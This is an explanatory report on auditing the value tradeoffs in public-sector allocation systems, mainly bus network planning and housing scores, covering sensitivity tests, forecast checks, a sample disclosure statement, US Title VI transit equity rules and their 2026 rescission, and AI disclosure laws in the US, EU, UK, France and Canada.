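In the ten-bus town, a weight of 51 boardings per point puts eight buses on ridership service and two on coverage. Doubling the weight leaves three on ridership and moves seven to coverage, while halving it leaves none on coverage. The eight-and-two plan is best only for weights between about 49 and 53, so anyone who knows the plan and the forecasts can work out the weight almost exactly. A weight that can double without changing the plan is a warning sign. In the formula Cho and Wu published for their bus networks,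 the penalty on unserved trips is so small compared with operator cost that doubling it would probably change the networks very little.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight reran the Mexican programme in this way, giving the same number of grants under different weights. The table shows the monthly averages they predicted.

| What decides the ranking | Consumption per person | School days missed per child | Sick days per child |
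|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 1999 score | – | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Equal weight on every household | 1.6% higher | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Effect on schooling only | 0.5% lower | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Effect on health only | 0.9% lower | 0.172 | 0.600 |

With equal weights, indigenous households would have ranked much higher than they did, but average consumption would have risen only 1.6%. Ranking by the effect on schooling would have favoured richer and smaller families and cut absences by about a seventh. Quite different lists of recipients can produce similar averages, so an auditor who wants to know whose interests a system favours has to look at who received the grants.

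For a scoring system, the equivalent test is to submit altered cases. The auditor takes one household on a housing list, changes a single fact and records the new score. If a third child adds 8 points and an eviction notice adds 24, the notice counts three times as much as a third child, and the auditor can compare that with the published rule. Changing details such as the applicant's name or the order of the answers should not affect the score. Altering facts in pairs also helps, because an eviction notice might earn points only for families. Fake applications on a live list would waste caseworkers' time, so the agency should provide a test copy or a public calculator. Testing a language model also requires repeating and rewording cases, because its answers can vary.

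Outsiders can change the facts in a case and see how the score changes, but this test doesn't show whether those facts are good proxies for need. The hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined didn't use race, so changing a patient's race would have left the score the same, even though Black patients were sicker than White patients with equal scores. Finding that gap required comparing the scores with health records.

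An auditor can test a system by changing its input data for a whole neighbourhood. If the system's stated tradeoff gives weight to need, adding 1,000 residents without cars to a neighbourhood that has no buses should raise the priority of a bus there. If the plan stays the same, the system may be counting only trips that people already make.

### Checking forecasts and route labels

Every weight that trades boardings for coverage relies on a forecast of boardings, which outsiders can check along with planners' broader predictions. The planners of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, expected it to draw commuters out of their cars and reduce sprawl, according to Access Magazine (2016). A team of academics that included McFadden set out to measure its actual effects, and McFadden used the system to test ideas about how people make choices.

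A forecast that is too high by the same proportion for every plan still distorts the tradeoff. Suppose each of the three networks would carry half the riders forecast. Network A would then have 2,000 more boardings than C instead of 4,000. Each added coverage point would mean giving up 50 boardings instead of 100, and a council that had rejected more coverage because it lost too many riders might have decided differently. Agencies should therefore publish the forecast for each rejected plan as well as the chosen one, so that outsiders can recalculate the tradeoff once they know how wrong the forecast was. For the US lung score, counting transplants by blood type exposed an error in the simulations within months.

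A budget split needs its own check, because the percentages depend on how planners label each piece of route. The agency can publish its list of route segments with the bus-hours, the load and the label for each, and an outside planner can then apply the same written rule without looking at the labels. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 bus-hours. That sounds reassuring, but if each labels 80% of the service as ridership, they would agree on about 68 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

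kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With 10 bus-hours in dispute, the agency has little basis for announcing that coverage has risen from 20% to 25%, because it could have produced that rise by reclassifying five bus-hours without changing any service. Having one person apply the same rule to both the old and the new network would rule that out.

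### A one-page statement

All these tests are easier if the agency records its decision before anyone questions it. One page is enough, and most of the entries come from work that staff have to do anyway. The example below is for the ten-bus town, if its board had chosen a floor. The vote and the review date are invented, and the other figures follow from the town's formulas.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
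| Goals | Carry as many riders as possible, and give residents of quiet districts a bus within walking distance |
| Measures | Boardings per day, from door sensors; percentage of residents within 400 metres of a stop |
| Floor | Coverage routes must add at least 10 percentage points of coverage; all other buses go where they carry the most riders |
| Plan and forecast | Eight ridership buses and two coverage buses, with 5,860 boardings a day |
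| Price of the floor | Removing one coverage bus would add about 49 boardings for each point lost |
| Rejected alternatives | Nine and one (6,100 boardings, 5 points); seven and three (5,590 boardings, 15 points) |
| Who decided | The transit board, by 5 votes to 2 at a public meeting; staff prepared the forecasts |
| Smaller budgets | Seven buses: five and two, 4,670 boardings, price 65 per point. Five buses: three and two, 3,660 boardings, price 87 per point. Below five, the board votes again |
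| Review date | March 2029, or earlier if boardings are more than 10% from the forecast |

An agency will be most tempted to leave out the entry for smaller budgets, because it shows which riders would lose service first. That entry is also the easiest to enforce. If the town loses half its fleet and runs four ridership buses and one coverage bus, any resident with a timetable can show that the board has broken its own rule.

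## What must agencies disclose by law?

The main US, EU, UK and Canadian rules require agencies to disclose things such as a system's existence, its risks, or its effects on different racial groups. They wouldn't oblige the ten-bus town's board to publish its one-page statement, so the board could comply without ever stating how many riders it would give up for a point of coverage. A US rule came closest to addressing the bus planner's problem, but the federal government removed most of that rule's legal basis in June 2026.

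### The US test for service changes

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, which includes most US bus networks. The Federal Transit Administration's *FTA Title VI Circular 4702.1B* (2012) explains how transit agencies should comply. Under the circular, agencies that run at least 50 vehicles on fixed routes at peak times in an urban area of 200,000 people or more must analyse any major service change in advance.

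After public comment, each board decided how big a change counted as major and how large a difference between groups counted as a disparate impact. A disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking decision harms one racial group more than others. In the circular's example, 60% of riders on the affected routes belong to minority groups, compared with 40% on the whole system, so the change may have a disparate impact.

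Suppose a transit agency with 100,000 riders wants to cut routes that 10,000 of them use, and its board has set a limit of 10 percentage points.

| | Minority riders | Other riders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Affected routes | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Share who lose service | 15% | 6.7% |

If the agency compares the minority share of riders on the affected routes (60%) with the share across the system (40%), the gap is 20 points and the change exceeds the 10-point limit. But the circular also describes comparing the share of each group that the change harms. By that measure, the gap is 8.3 points and the change passes. Whichever comparison the agency uses, a minority rider is 2.25 times as likely as another rider to lose service. A published limit of 10 points therefore means little unless the board also publishes what it is comparing.

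An agency could still make a change that exceeded the limit if it had a substantial legitimate reason and could show that no less harmful alternative would meet its goals. The second condition gave the agency a reason to look for a fairer version of the plan.

The test measures how a loss is distributed across groups, not its size. If 40% of riders on the affected routes had belonged to minority groups, the gap would have been zero whether the agency cut service for 10,000 people or for everyone. Adegoke (2026) makes this complaint in *How Your City Can Pass Its Federal Transit Equity Test* on behalf of a worker whose shift ends at 11 p.m. but whose last bus leaves at 7 p.m.

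Adegoke and colleagues at Syracuse University mapped "transit deserts" in four cities, then checked the flagged neighbourhoods against five minimum standards, including a bus every 30 minutes at rush hour and at least 12 hours of service a day. A neighbourhood that missed three of the five counted as unserved. None of Philadelphia's flagged neighbourhoods counted as unserved, compared with about four in ten in Dallas and more than half in Nashville. The maps are good evidence that a relative measure can hide a lack of service, but they use a different calculation from the federal Title VI test, so they don't show how often a harmful cut passes it.

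Another part of the circular, which comes closer to stating a tradeoff, requires every agency with fixed routes to set numerical standards for crowding, time between buses, punctuality and the availability of service. This applies to small operators too, according to National RTAP's *Transit Manager's Toolkit*, a guide for rural agencies. For example, an agency might set a standard that a certain percentage of residents will live within a quarter mile of a bus, or that buses will run every 15 minutes at peak times in the densest districts and every 30 minutes elsewhere.

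A board that adopts both has set a coverage floor and a rule for allocating service frequency by density. Residents could learn a good deal about its priorities from these. But the board may set the floor so low that it never affects a decision. The circular also doesn't require the board to disclose how many riders it gives up to maintain the floor or which alternatives it rejected.

Large agencies must also check their performance against these standards at least every three years, using a sample of minority and other routes, and have their boards approve the results. A route counts as a minority route if at least a third of its mileage is in areas where the minority share of the population is above average. An express bus that crosses such areas without picking anyone up could qualify, so the circular lets agencies correct the labels with ridership data. As with ridership and coverage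 labels, an outsider needs the list of routes to check the result.

### How the test lost its legal basis

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed such liability from its Title VI regulations in December. The Department of Transportation did the same on 11 June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar decision for schools in July.

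The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Transportation's Title VI Regulations* (2026) limits the ban to intentional discrimination. This change matters more because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private citizens couldn't sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations, so riders have since depended on federal officials to act. In 2009 the advocacy group Public Advocates complained that BART hadn't properly analysed the effects of its planned Oakland Airport Connector, and the next year the FTA withheld $70 million of stimulus money from the project.

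The department argued that Congress had banned only intentional discrimination, and that the threat of liability pushed agencies to consider race when they should ignore it. It also wanted to reduce costs, but its figures are modest. The FTA estimated that about 100 larger transit agencies each spent 45 hours a year preparing a Title VI submission. Neither the department nor the FTA had a separate figure for the disparate-impact work. The estimate may also leave out the analysis of individual route changes, which can be substantial. Even so, the case for the repeal rests much more on the legal argument than on the cost.

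The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) has withdrawn two documents related to its Title VI circular: its environmental justice guidance (*Notice of Withdrawal of Environmental Justice Guidance*, 2025) and its equal employment circular (*Notice of Withdrawal of Guidance Circular 4704.1A*). But in late July 2026 its website still listed the Title VI circular, which the agency had described in 2021 as containing binding obligations.

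The section of the circular that requires equity analyses cites two paragraphs of the department's regulations, and the June rule deleted both. The department also expects agencies' submissions to be shorter because agencies no longer need to include disparate-impact policies. The duty to collect data on riders' race and ethnicity rests on a paragraph that the department kept.

On 26 August the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) ordered the FTA and its other branches to submit new or updated draft guidance by 24 December. As of early December, the circular still describes the analysis for agencies that cut routes, but the department has promised not to act on unequal effects alone. Adegoke, writing in October, still called the analysis a legal requirement. Public Advocates warned that the rule put the circular at serious risk, which seems to describe agencies' position better. State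 law can still matter, and California has its own protections.

The repeal may also discourage agencies from doing the analysis voluntarily. The department says it can still use data on unequal outcomes to help prove intentional discrimination, so a cautious lawyer might advise a board to produce no more than the law requires. That worry doesn't apply to a coverage floor, a budget split or the number of boardings given up per point of coverage, because a board can calculate these without knowing anyone's race.

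### Rules written for AI

Newer rules apply to AI in general. They differ in whom they bind and in how much the public gets to see.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What they have to record | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US budget office memorandum, 2025 | Federal agencies using "high-impact" AI | Purpose, data quality, effects on civil rights and privacy | A yearly inventory of AI uses |
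| EU AI Act, 2024 | Public bodies using "high-risk" AI, and its developers | People affected, risks, human oversight | A summary in a database |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and some other national bodies | Purpose, role in decisions, data, risks | The record itself |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Answers to a risk questionnaire | The results |

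The US memorandum M-25-21 covers AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test and monitor these systems and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum applies only to the federal government's own systems, so it doesn't cover a bus optimizer that a city buys, even if a federal grant pays for the software.

The EU's AI Act counts a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or if it sets priorities for sending out ambulances. Before using one, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups the system could affect, what harm they might suffer, who will supervise it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It doesn't have to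 state how the system scores people, such as how many points a housing office gives for an eviction.

The Act requires developers to document what the system is designed to optimise for and how much its different parameters matter. This comes close to a statement of the tradeoff, but the documentation is available to regulators on request, not to the public. People who are refused a service can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which would help them understand their own case more than the policy.

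Many of the systems in earlier examples may fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only applies rules written by people, which probably excludes a points formula for a waiting list. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude some conventional optimization software. The Act would cover a language model that ranks homeless households but might not cover a formula with a fixed weight on each answer, although the formula's weights are easier to publish.

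The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Agencies should confirm which date now applies.

French law goes further than the EU's. Since 2017, anyone subject to an official decision based on an algorithm has been able to ask for the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to their own case. For example, an applicant could find out that an eviction notice was worth 24 points. The right covers only decisions about individuals, so a resident who loses a bus service in a network redesign can't use it to learn how the planners valued coverage.

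### British and Canadian records

The UK announced in February 2024 that its recording standard would become compulsory for government departments. The requirement is government policy, not an act of Parliament, and local councils, which run much of the country's housing and road repair, can choose whether to take part. A record has a short summary for the public and a longer section for specialists, which covers the tool's owner, its role in the decision, its data and its risks. A department can describe a model in some detail there, but the template has no entry for how much weight each goal gets relative to the others.

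Canada's questionnaire gives each system a risk score that places it in one of four levels. Systems at higher levels need more outside review and more human involvement. A department can lower a system's score by taking enough precautions, such as consulting the people affected. This would move a system with 52% of the maximum score from the third level, which starts at 51%, to the second. The published result shows how risky the department thinks the system is, but two systems that rank applicants in opposite orders could get the same score.

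Neither scheme would necessarily have exposed the problems in the UK's liver score or Boston's school places, because those problems depended on details that a general description would leave out. The US lung score, with its published weights and curves, is still the best example of disclosure. Its weights became public through the transplant policy process, which predates the rules on AI.

### Why agencies disclose less than they could

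Vendors often treat their software as a trade secret, and public bodies sometimes do the same with their own. Around 2011, Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people on low incomes, used a formula to cut the home-care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. The state at first refused to reveal the formula, which came out only when the people affected sued. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state had relied on flawed data and had violated their right to due process.

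A company has a fair claim to protect the way its optimizer searches through millions of possible networks, because that is what it sells. Its claim to keep the weights secret is much weaker, since they represent the agency's policy and a competitor would gain little from learning that one city values a point of coverage at 75 boardings. A contract can let the vendor keep its code while the agency owns and publishes the objective function, the weights and the floors. The agency should also get the right to run its own tests. Canada's directive asks federal departments to secure access to proprietary systems for testing, and its questionnaire raises the risk score of a system whose algorithm is a trade secret.

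This division fails when the vendor has built the value judgment into the product, as with the hospital program that used medical spending as a proxy for need. The vendor may then consider the choice of what to predict part of its design. An agency can still refuse to buy the product unless it comes with a sentence saying what the score predicts.

Small agencies have a stronger case than large ones for disclosing less because of cost. A rural operator with six buses has nobody to run an optimizer at four different budgets. It could publish a coverage standard and a map of the streets that would lose service first, which takes an experienced planner an afternoon. Large agencies have usually calculated the alternatives already, so they mainly need to save them and publish them online.

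Agencies also worry about people gaming their systems, and the UK standard lets departments withhold information that would be exempt from release under freedom of information law. Gaming is a minor concern for bus networks, since no one can get a route by filling in a form differently. Even a housing authority that keeps part of its points system secret could publish each group's chance of getting a place at several budgets, because applicants can't use that table to raise their own scores.
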